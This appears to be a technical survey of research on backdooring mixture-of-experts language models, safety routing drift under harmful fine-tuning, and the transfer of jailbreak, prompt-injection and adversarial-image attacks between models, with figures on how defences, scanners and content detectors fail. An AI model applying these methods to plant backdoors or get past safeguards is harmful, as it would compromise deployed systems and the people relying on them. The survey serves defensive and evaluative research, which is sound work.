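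Ordinary performance was nearly the same whether the backdoor went into rarely used experts or the busiest ones, although rarely used experts were chosen to protect that performance. They gave higher success rates in three of four comparisons. For the insult on Mixtral, the success rate was 97.8% with rarely used experts, 96.2% with moderately used ones and 84.5% with the busiest.

The chosen experts are nevertheless essential to the finished backdoor. When Wang and colleagues restored the original parameters of only those two experts, the success rate on 200 triggered inputs per model fell from at least 98% to zero. Blocking the experts' output also reduced it to zero. Doing the same to two other experts made almost no difference. But forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the insult, so the backdoor also depends on the trigger's own representation.

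It is less clear how far the trigger changes the routing. In Mixtral, the trigger reached at least one of the two altered experts in all 600 test inputs on news stories, but two tokens routed at random would do so about 71% of the time. In OLMoE, the trigger also reached an altered expert in all 600 inputs, compared with about 42% expected from random routing.

### Defences against BadMoE

Wang and colleagues tried six general-purpose defences on one backdoored copy of Mixtral, including further fine-tuning, pruning (removing parameters that seem unimportant) and storing the parameters at lower precision. The attack's success rate, originally 100%, stayed between 81.5% and 99.0%. A longer round of fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples left it at 92.5%. A seventh defence, a scanner called BAIT, flagged none of the six backdoored models they tested it on.

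Defences aimed at the experts worked better but damaged the model. Deleting rarely used experts in every layer removed the backdoor but lowered the quality score for Mixtral's ordinary answers from 5.89 to 3.27 out of 10. Masking the least-used experts and rerouting their tokens did less damage. It cut the backdoor's success rate to 18.0% on Mixtral and 0.5% on OLMoE, with quality scores of 5.30 and 4.47, but it also lowered Mixtral's accuracy at classifying products from 74.8% to 56.3%. An attacker who expected either defence could put the backdoor in more frequently used experts, which worked nearly as well in several of the tests above.

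A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can compare it with the suspect model. This comparison located both altered experts, but it could not reliably show that the changes were malicious, because harmless fine-tuning changed parameters by about as much. Routing statistics were close to useless. The most useful sign was the size of the experts' outputs, which flagged 55% of test prompts on the backdoored model and 1% on a harmlessly fine-tuned one.

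### What other backdoors require

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, a backdoor attack that routes inputs containing the trigger only to a set of "sensitive" experts, those whose gradients differ most between poisoned and clean training examples. The attacker needs access to the training data and poisons half of it in the main tests. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker must also control the routing while the model is in use. The attack would therefore suit a dishonest operator better than someone who only publishes a model. Zhao and colleagues describe one such operator, a company whose review-writing assistant secretly favours paying clients.

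BadSwitch succeeded on 100% of film reviews on DeepSeek-MoE when it used its own routing rule. When Wang and colleagues ran an adapted version on the same model with normal routing, the rate was 9.3%. Restricting the experts may still add little to the attack. On Switch Transformer, which has eight experts per layer, BadSwitch reached 90.4% when restricted to three experts and 87.0% when allowed all eight. Choosing experts at random lowered the rate to 53.4% in one test and 42.0% in another, so a poor choice lowers the rate more than a good one raises it.

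Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, describe Load Hijack, a backdoor that slows a service. The attacker changes only the router, so that text after the trigger goes to experts on one GPU. Their first attempt sent all text there, even without the trigger. They fixed this by training the router first to avoid those experts on ordinary text, then to respond to the trigger, and finally to route ordinary text more as it originally did.

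The finished backdoor sent 92% to 96% of expert selections to the chosen experts on three models. On Mixtral, spread over four GPUs, the busiest GPU received 3.78 times an even share, close to the maximum of 4 under the formula that Huang and colleagues used for RepetitionCurse. The 99th-percentile waiting time grew by 43%, and the service processed 14% less text in the same time. These figures compare traffic in which every request contained the trigger with ordinary traffic.

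Even without the trigger, the backdoor raised Mixtral's perplexity on web text from 9.1 to 12.2, which a buyer who compared the model with the original would probably notice. The attacker must know which GPU holds which experts, and the attack assumes that the service doesn't move experts between GPUs. Counting the expert selections each GPU handled revealed the attack when at least 20% of requests contained the trigger, but not at 10%. Retraining the router on ordinary text for 2.8 hours removed the backdoor.

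Two studies show other ways to plant backdoors in image models. These models divide a picture into patches, and many of them process only some of the patches. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) puts triggers on the patches that the router is most likely to keep. The attacker only has to add altered pictures to the training data and doesn't need to know the exact model. According to the abstract, poisoning 0.01% of the data gave a success rate of over 83%. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes a backdoor that depends on expert capacity, which is set when the model is served. The attacker trains one layer to respond to the trigger and a later one to cancel the response at normal capacity, so that the backdoor can return when the capacity is changed.

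| Attack | What the attacker alters | Further requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Two experts and parts of the attention layers | Someone must use the altered model | Fixed label or phrase |
| BadSwitch | Training data and model | Control of routing during use | Chosen output |
| Load Hijack | Router | Knowledge of where the service puts its experts | Slower responses |
| BadPatches | Training images and their labels | Someone must train on the altered data | Wrong image label |
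| *Capacity Overflow* | An attention layer and two MoE layers | A change in expert capacity | Wrong image label |

### Safety routing drift

Fine-tuning can change a model's routing even when nobody plants a trigger. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this change "safety routing drift" when it affects harmful requests. They give the same request to the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the router's probabilities at the last token. If $p_i$ is the original probability of expert $i$ and $q_i$ the new one, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

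$$d = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The drift is zero if the probabilities are identical, but a nonzero drift does not show whether different experts ran. In the earlier four-expert example, raising the third score from 1.4 to 1.6 replaces one expert and gives a drift of only 0.004. Raising the first score from 2.0 to 3.0 gives a drift of 0.12, but the router still selects the same two experts.

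Kim and colleagues followed the drift during training in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Harmless fine-tuning used 5,500 general instructions, while harmful fine-tuning used 500 harmful examples mixed with 5,000 dialogues to summarise. Drift grew in both cases, but more under harmful fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose with the drift. Harmful fine-tuning raised this share from 0% to 62% in OLMoE, from 3% to 49% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 0% to 70% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Harmless fine-tuning caused a smaller but noticeable rise.

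Kim and colleagues found a strong correlation between routing drift and unsafe answers, and concluded that drift undermines safety by keeping harmful requests away from the experts that handle them. But drift and unsafe answers both increase during training, so almost anything that training changes steadily would show a similar correlation. Fine-tuning, like an adversarial prompt, could shift the routing and weaken refusals without one causing the other.

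### A penalty on drift

The remedy, SafeMoE, penalises changes in routing during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues record the original model's routing on 100 harmful requests. They then fine-tune as usual but pause periodically, by default once per pass through the data, to train the model back towards the recorded routing. The penalty is the KL divergence between the recorded and current routing, averaged over all layers, and a temperature setting can make it concentrate on the highest-ranked experts. Load Hijack uses a similar penalty for the opposite purpose, to hide its changes on ordinary text.

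The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers. The first three models were trained on the mixed data to summarise dialogues, and the other five were trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
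| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

On the first three models, SafeMoE beat all four rival defences, the best of which left 13%, 11% and 25% of answers unsafe. Summarisation scores were at most one point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Protection was weaker when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to write database queries, with 17% of answers unsafe, down from 64%. The penalty added 2.1% to OLMoE's training time, or 17 seconds on a run of about 13 minutes, and 2.3% when they trained all of its parameters.

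These are strong results for a defence that adds little overhead. They are better evidence that drift matters than the correlation is, because Kim and colleagues intervened on drift, but they don't show that expert selection itself preserves refusals. To keep every expert's probability the same, the model must hold the last token's vector nearly constant in all the directions the router uses. The penalty may therefore preserve the model's recognition of harmful requests more generally, including information that attention uses. In RASET, Zhang and colleagues removed most refusals by retraining a few experts while much of the routing stayed the same, so an attacker who can choose which parameters to train may be able to get around the penalty.

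### Who is exposed

Companies that build services on downloaded weights are exposed to BadMoE and Load Hijack, especially if they use a modified version from an unfamiliar publisher. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a probable backdoor in a model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They recommend checking where a model came from and whether its files match the publisher's. These checks catch tampering between the publisher and the user, but not a backdoor that the publisher put there. The 92.5% attack success rate after clean training suggests that further fine-tuning on the company's own data does not reliably remove a backdoor either.

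Providers that offer fine-tuning face a different attacker, a customer who supplies examples but never sees the parameters. Such a customer can't carry out BadMoE as described, because the attack needs gradients and control over which experts to train. The customer can still weaken refusals with harmful examples or plant a conventional backdoor with poisoned data. Even harmless examples can make a model less safe without an honest customer noticing. SafeMoE is practical for these providers because they run the training themselves and can apply its penalty whatever data a customer uploads. It doesn't protect against someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them without the penalty.

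## When adversarial inputs transfer between language models

Researchers tested whether prompts optimised on open models transfer to commercial services well before anyone added a routing term to the search, and their results are the baseline for judging routing attacks. A prompt optimised without that term may also work on a commercial MoE model, so a routing attack's success there does not by itself show that steering the router helped.

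Adversarial text transfers unevenly between models. In 2023, strings optimised on small open models worked on several commercial models. In tests on newer models, such strings transferred within one model family but hardly at all to other developers' models. Altered images transfer much more reliably, but they mostly change how a model interprets the image rather than whether it refuses a request.

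### The results of 2023

The best-known transfer results come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues used two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, as surrogates, each in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They optimised two strings on the Vicuna models and a third on all four models, using 25 harmful requests. They then attached the strings to 388 new requests, sent these to five commercial models, and counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request.

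| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| String from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these four inputs works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

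In the last row, each request had four chances to succeed. PaLM 2 had more, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight of its answers to each input and counted a success if any complied. The paper's text gives higher figures than the table for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The rows for single strings better show how well one input transfers. Their success rates are still impressive, since the optimisation used neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4.

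Adding the Guanaco models as surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Only one string came from the larger set of surrogates, so luck may account for some of the difference. Joining the strings raised the success rate greatly on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

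Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. During the first half of the 500 steps, success on the commercial models rose as the string improved on the surrogates. After that, the string kept improving slightly on the surrogates while its success elsewhere declined. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting to peculiarities of the surrogates. A routing attack could overfit in the same way, so a lower routing loss on the surrogate need not mean better transfer.

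Zou and colleagues also suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. This made Vicuna partly a distilled copy of the target, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copies. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see if transfer to those models improved. In a comparison close to this, they found that strings optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a set of black-box models. This suggests the source of a surrogate's training data matters, but an average over several targets doesn't show whether the strings worked especially well on Claude. Distillation from ChatGPT also cannot easily explain the 31.7% success rate on PaLM 2, a Google model.

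The original test would be hard to repeat because Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. Trying the same strings today would mainly test whether the companies had blocked them, so later evidence has to come from new strings and new targets.

### Within one family and beyond it

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, optimised GCG inputs on a single open model and tried them on seven others. Their attacks are prompt injections, not jailbreaks. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The instruction might be to send a message or delete a file. The experiments ran in AgentDojo, a simulation of office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service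 Slack. Software checks whether the agent carried out the action, which avoids the doubts about automatic judges that affect jailbreak studies.

Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four settings, which gave 80 pairs. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, but left the instruction in plain words. The single-task search produced a separate injection for each pair, while the universal search produced one set of tokens for 18 training pairs from three of the settings. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and tested every result six times. On Qwen3-4B, a small dense model from Alibaba, the single-task injections succeeded 23.0% of the time and the universal ones 24.1%.

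The transfer test used 20 pairs for which GCG had found an injection that worked on Qwen3-4B, which is why the surrogate's success rates are much higher in the table than over all 80 pairs.

| Model | Relation to the surrogate | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | The surrogate itself | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Larger dense model, same family | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE model, same family | 24.4% | 29.6% |
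| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | MoE model, same family | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other developer | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Other developers | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The selection of pairs favours the surrogate, so the drop from Qwen3-4B to the larger Qwen models looks steeper than it probably is. This selection cannot explain the gap between the Qwen models and the rest, because all the targets faced the same injections. The pattern is roughly what we would expect if Zou and colleagues were right about distillation, since models from one family tend to share much of their training.

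Universal injections were less successful than single-task ones on the surrogate but more successful on every other Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, compared with two-fifths for single-task injections. Requiring an input to work in many situations may limit how much the search can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate.

The Qwen3-235B result is the most relevant to routing attacks. The surrogate was a dense model and GCG had no routing objective, yet the injections worked on a related MoE model about a quarter of the time. The single-task rate was almost identical to that on the dense Qwen3-32B. The universal rate was six points lower, but the two models differ in size as well as design. Inputs can evidently transfer to an MoE model without being optimized to influence its routing. To show that a routing objective improves transfer,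 researchers therefore need to compare it with ordinary GCG on the same surrogate and target.

Some of the success within the family may have come from the attacker's instruction itself rather than the optimised tokens around it. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the Slack setting and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. Testing the instruction alone on each target would show how much the optimised tokens added.

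The low rates on GPT-5 partly reflect how hard the model is to attack by any method. Hofer and colleagues also used TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an injection based on what the target does. TAP needs many queries to the target but no access to its parameters. It succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice as often as GCG, but only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. GPT-5 often responded with a request for more details instead of acting, which defeats an injection that depends on the agent acting alone. But repeated attempts with TAP's universal injections worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, so poor transfer doesn't mean that a target is safe from an attacker who can query it.

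TAP was also faster than GCG. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours instead of 1.5, and a universal search took 2.4 hours instead of 21.9. But TAP depended on a capable attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 in that role, the success rate of the universal injections on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much gradients help GCG. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-selected tokens with random ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. On Qwen3-4B in the Slack and office settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the normal one about 25%. Xu and Belguith's argument that top-k selection handicaps GCG depends on accurate gradients being useful. If gradients contribute little even on a dense model, making them less accurate should barely weaken the attack. However, the comparison covers only prompt injection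 on one small model, and gradients may be more useful for jailbreaks.

The study does not overturn the 2023 results. It used one surrogate with four billion parameters, whereas Zou and colleagues used up to four surrogates. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that more surrogates might improve transfer between families. Making an agent perform an exact action is also harder than getting a chatbot to comply. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. But they also cite two other research groups that reported transfer to closed models, one using a search without gradients and the other using reinforcement learning. Broad transfer may still be possible, but attackers can't rely on it when they run plain GCG on one small model.

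### Moving a request away from refusal

Knowing that strings transfer between related models doesn't explain what a successful string does. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked to the refusal direction for an explanation. This is the direction Marbut and colleagues subtracted to weaken refusals. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used GCG to produce 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, then tried every string on the other requests. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within the same model.

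Write $a$ for the vector at the end of a plain request, $a'$ for the vector after adding a string, and $d$ for the refusal direction. The string's push is the drop in alignment with refusal:

$$\text{push} = a \cdot d - a' \cdot d$$

If the string lowers the product from 10 to 4, the push is 6. Ball and colleagues also measured how closely the plain request aligned with refusal and how far the string moved the vector in other directions.

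Across 990,000 combinations of string and request per model, a larger push went with greater success in all four models. When Ball and colleagues ran a separate regression for each measure, the odds of success were about 3.6 times higher in Llama 3.2, and 35 times higher in Llama 2, for each standard deviation increase in the push. When they considered the three measures together, requests that aligned more closely with refusal were harder to jailbreak in three of the models. Movement in other directions was associated with more success in two models and less in the other two. Similarity between a new request and the one used to find the string explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so strings don't work mainly on similar requests.

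The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, covering only Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than strings from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak. A larger push was again associated with success on Qwen2.5, but too few strings succeeded on Llama 3.2 to establish a pattern. A surrogate that resists attack may force the search to find stronger strings, but one pair of models is not enough evidence to confirm this.

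A correlation between push and success has the same weakness as the routing measurements in the RouteHijack study, because something else about a string might cause both. Ball and colleagues therefore added a reward for push to GCG's objective and ran the altered search on Llama 3.2. With the best of six settings, average success over combinations of string and request rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Rewarding movement in other directions raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000. The strongest settings made the attack worse. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to change their alignment with refusal. This had the expected effect, but the correlations with success were only −0.08 and −0.18.

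These interventions support the account, but they don't show that it explains much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful attacks. They also don't explain why a string fails on another developer's model. An attacker can calculate the push on a surrogate but not on a closed target, so the measure is useful only to the extent that the two models respond to the string in the same way.

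### Taking over attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect of a GCG string to the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. The string can affect the response only if attention carries information from it to these tokens or to the answer itself.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used Gemma 2, a small dense model, to produce 1,200 strings, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. When they blocked attention from the string to the fixed tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Most still failed under the same block when the answer was started with a phrase of agreement, so that the string no longer had to produce one.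 The string therefore does more than obtain an agreeable opening, which is all that GCG explicitly optimises.

They also tried the reverse, inserting attention outputs at the fixed tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests. This turned most of the failures into successes, even though the text of the failed prompts did not change.

To measure how strongly a string controls this part of the prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last token, $Y$, into contributions from different parts of the text. The dominance of a part $S$, which contributes $Y_S$, is

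$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{Y \cdot Y}$$

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to one, so if the string's contribution is 0.9 times the total output, the string scores 0.9 and everything else combined scores 0.1. GCG strings contributed about one and a half times as much as other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared in the later layers.

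Strings with greater dominance also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was strongest. The pattern persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated dominance only from attempts the model refused, so dominance is probably not just a by-product of compliance.

Their interventions had larger effects than those of Ball and colleagues. Adding an attention reward to GCG raised the average share of requests on which a string worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen2.5, where strings already worked widely, the share rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%. Shrinking the strongest 1% of attention contributions to a tenth of their size cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, while MMLU scores fell by at most one point. The searches that produced the strings for that test did not account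 for the defence, so an adapted attack might do better.

Ben-Tov and colleagues explain why some strings work on many requests, but they did not test transfer between models. Their account is compatible with that of Ball and colleagues, because a string that crowds out the harmful request would also make the final vector less like that of a harmful prompt. Both accounts describe what a string must do inside a model, but they don't determine which tokens will do it in another model. This may explain why strings can share a mechanism and still fail to transfer between model families.

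Both accounts could also explain routing changes. The models in these experiments are dense, but in an MoE model, a string that dominated attention at the last prompt token would also change the router's input vector there, which is where Xu and colleagues measured the effect of RouteHijack. Routing would therefore probably shift even under plain GCG.

### Shared training data

Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer might be unavoidable between models trained on similar text. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) develops this idea into an attack. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. The attacker fixes the desired answer and has the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. If different models have learned similar relationships between prompts and answers, the same prompt should work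 on many of them.

The argument treats the search as repeated sampling. If each generated prompt has a probability $\alpha$ of working on the target, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent prompts works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N$$

If each prompt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 prompts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Stronger safety training should lower $\alpha$, so the attacker would need more prompts.

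The generated prompts succeeded on all the test requests on Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, without any optimisation on those models. On three versions of Llama 3 with extra training against attacks, their success rates were 88%, 98% and 100%. GCG, optimised directly on the same three versions, had success rates between 1% and 20%. The abstract also reports transfer to proprietary models.

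A request counts as broken here if any of the sampled prompts succeeds, so these rates are a poor measure of how often a single prompt transfers. The attack also generates a whole fluent prompt, whereas GCG adds odd tokens to a fixed request. The results fit the explanation that models trained on similar text share weaknesses, but they don't isolate training data as the cause. They do show that adversarial prompts can transfer better than GCG strings do.

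### Images on commercial services

Adversarial images have transferred more successfully to recent commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to photographs so that a model would describe an entirely different scene. They used three open versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, as surrogates. For each photograph, they chose a target image, such as a market scene, and searched for changes that would bring the photograph's representation closer to the target's. Each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search did not query the commercial services.

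Nie and colleagues judged each attack by asking the service to describe both the altered photograph and the target image. Another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods using the same surrogates averaged 36.2% and 44.0%.

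Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to using several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last. They found that some of these layers resembled the image encoders of two open target models more closely than the final layers did. They also varied the search conditions to keep the change from fitting one surrogate too closely. More surrogates helped, as they sometimes did in the tests of Zou and colleagues. Average success on six services was 81.4% with three surrogates and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. The size of the change had a larger effect, as limiting it to eight steps per colour value cut the average to 47.7%.

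An attack of this kind makes the model misperceive an image, and it can succeed without weakening the model's refusals. For example, a model that mistakes a harmless street for a harmless market has not broken any safety rule. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those for jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues, whom Nie and colleagues cite, reported failing to find image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models.

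Misperception can still defeat a safety system. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues asked models to detect illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content in pictures. The attack reduced the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, a model described a violent picture as people walking near a wall. More reasoning did not reliably help, since a model that misperceives the picture can reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

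There are also technical reasons to expect images to transfer better than text. An attacker can adjust every part of an image in tiny steps, so gradients predict the effect of each change well. In text, the attacker must replace whole tokens, which Zou and colleagues identify as a major difficulty for automated search. The image attack also targets a general description of a scene, which many image encoders represent similarly, whereas a string that weakens refusals has to overcome safety training that differs between developers.

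The image results are weak evidence that a text prompt optimised on an open MoE model will transfer to a commercial one, and they don't support a routing explanation. Gemini 3.1 is probably an MoE model, but the search used only CLIP and had no routing objective. Any change in which experts the target activated could simply be the result of receiving what was, in effect, a different picture.

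## Transfer to fine-tuned and sibling models

An adversarial prompt is most likely to transfer when the target shares the surrogate's architecture and starting weights, as a fine-tuned version does. Prompts that steer routing often still work after fine-tuning, sometimes almost as well as before. But prompts from plain GCG hold up about as well, so shared weights seem to preserve many weaknesses, not only those in the router.

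### Why shared weights help

An expert's number is arbitrary. Swapping experts 17 and 42 in one layer, along with their rows in the router matrix, would not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect expert 17 to serve the same purpose in two models that started from different random weights, even if they have the same number of experts. A fine-tuned model, however, inherits its experts and router from its parent, so its expert 17 is a slightly altered version of the parent's. If expert 17 was more active in the parent's refusals, it is probably more active in the fine-tuned model's refusals too.

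The prompt also has to push the router in much the same way. Fine-tuning changes a token's vector $x$ by some amount $\Delta x$ and an expert's router row $w_i$ by $\Delta w_i$, so the expert's new score is

$$h_i' = (w_i + \Delta w_i) \cdot (x + \Delta x) = h_i + w_i \cdot \Delta x + \Delta w_i \cdot x + \Delta w_i \cdot \Delta x$$

The attack still works if the added terms are smaller than the margin it created. In the earlier four-expert example, a prompt raised the third expert's score to 1.6, just above the second expert's 1.5. If fine-tuning lowered the third expert's score by 0.15, that prompt would no longer cause the switch, but a prompt that had raised the score to 1.9 still would.

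Attention and the refusal direction also carry over from the parent, and neither depends on a router. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised GCG prompts on several open models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts from a target's own parent transferred significantly better than prompts from unrelated models. A linear classifier could also identify the transferable prompts using only the parent's internal vectors, so the properties that make a prompt transferable seem to exist before fine-tuning.

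The attacker needs to know which open model the target came from. Fei and colleagues cite research on fingerprinting, which tries to infer this from a service's behaviour.

### Hosted copies of open models

In the simplest case, a company hosts an open model unmodified and sells access to it. Xu and Belguith mention OpenRouter, a platform that offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers. An attacker can download the same weights, optimise a prompt on them and send it to the host, so the prompt doesn't have to transfer between models.

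Fei and colleagues give this as a practical reason to care about white-box results. But measuring routing loss requires access to the router, so their results come from copies they controlled, and a host can run the model under different conditions. It may put a system prompt before the user's message, which changes what attention passes to later tokens. Safety-related system prompts weakened Marbut and colleagues' expert-level steering, and they might also weaken a string optimised without them. The host may also filter requests or answers, and a string of odd tokens is fairly easy to notice.

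Numerical precision can also affect transfer. Hosts often store weights and intermediate values with fewer digits to save memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so router scores of 1.500 and 1.503 round to the same value. The token may then go to a different expert than on the attacker's machine, and the difference carries into later layers. Calculating the scores more precisely doesn't fully prevent this, because rounding in earlier layers has already changed the router's input. Strings that only just achieve the intended routing are the most easily disrupted. A string that works on hundreds of different requests already works despite much larger changes, so precision probably matters less than system prompts and filters. Neither attack study measured any of these effects on a hosted copy of its surrogate.

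Xu and Belguith also tried to reduce the computation such attacks need. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 2,000 requests paired with strings that had worked on Qwen1.5-MoE. It could then write a string for a new request without any search. These strings succeeded on 17.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 4.2% for plain requests. But the generator offers an attacker little, because the single string from the full search worked far more often on the same model and can be reused without another search.

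### RouteHijack on five related models

To test transfer, Xu and Belguith attached the reusable strings from three surrogates, unchanged, to requests sent to five related models. The last column gives the ASR on the surrogate itself.

| Target | Main difference from the surrogate | No attack | RouteHijack | RouteHijack on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Earlier release that can reason before answering | 6.4% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
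| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Always reasons before answering | 0.6% | 27.8% | 70.6% |
| notux-8x7b (Mixtral) | Fine-tuned on human preferences | 23.9% | 41.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, coding version | Fine-tuned on code | 88.9% | 95.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, Wikihow version | Fine-tuned on how-to texts | 18.5% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Average | | 27.7% | 61.2% | |

The coding model rarely refused even before the attack, so its 95.9% is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Without that model, the average rises from about 12% to 53%, a larger gain than when it is included.

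The thinking version of Qwen3 resisted best, but the attack success rate on it still rose from 0.6% to 27.8%. Xu and Belguith attribute its resistance to stronger safety training of its reasoning. RouteHijack steers routing only at the last prompt token and penalises refusal words only in the first few tokens of output, so a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to recover. But reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. Strings optimised directly on two other reasoning models, Hunyuan-A13B and Pangu-Pro-MoE, worked on more than half of requests.

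The Wikihow model, the target with the largest gain, is a sibling of its surrogate, Qwen1.5-MoE's chat model. Its Hugging Face page, MaziyarPanahi's *Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Wikihow*, lists the base model as its starting point, although both attack studies describe it as a fine-tuned version of the chat model. The two models share their pretraining, but the Wikihow model never received the chat model's safety training, so the string can't have worked by undoing that training. More likely, it exploits something that both models learned in pretraining.

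The Wikihow model's low ASR without an attack may reflect poor answers as well as refusals. MaziyarPanahi reports that the model scores only 29.5 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

Xu and Belguith conclude that the attack transfers because fine-tuning leaves routing largely intact. But they measured routing only in the surrogates and tried no other attack on the five related models, so their results show that the strings transfer without establishing that routing is the reason.

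### Requests inside images

Xu and Belguith also tested three MoE models that accept images. They added an optimised string to each harmful request and turned the whole text into an image. Average ASR across the three models rose from 2.47% to 38.7%, with increases from 0% to 35.3% on Qwen3.5-35B, from 0% to 31.7% on Qwen3.5-122B, and from 7.4% to 49.2% on Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL.

It is unclear whether this counts as transfer between models, because Xu and Belguith name no surrogate for these tests and write only that they produced the string "on the text modality". If they optimised it on the language part of each target, the surrogate and target had the same weights, and only the form of the input changed. If they reused strings from their seven text models, the result would be much more impressive, because no target would share its surrogate's weights. The Qwen3.5 models belong to a newer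 generation, and none of the seven came from Moonshot AI. But the argument about expert 17 would then not apply.

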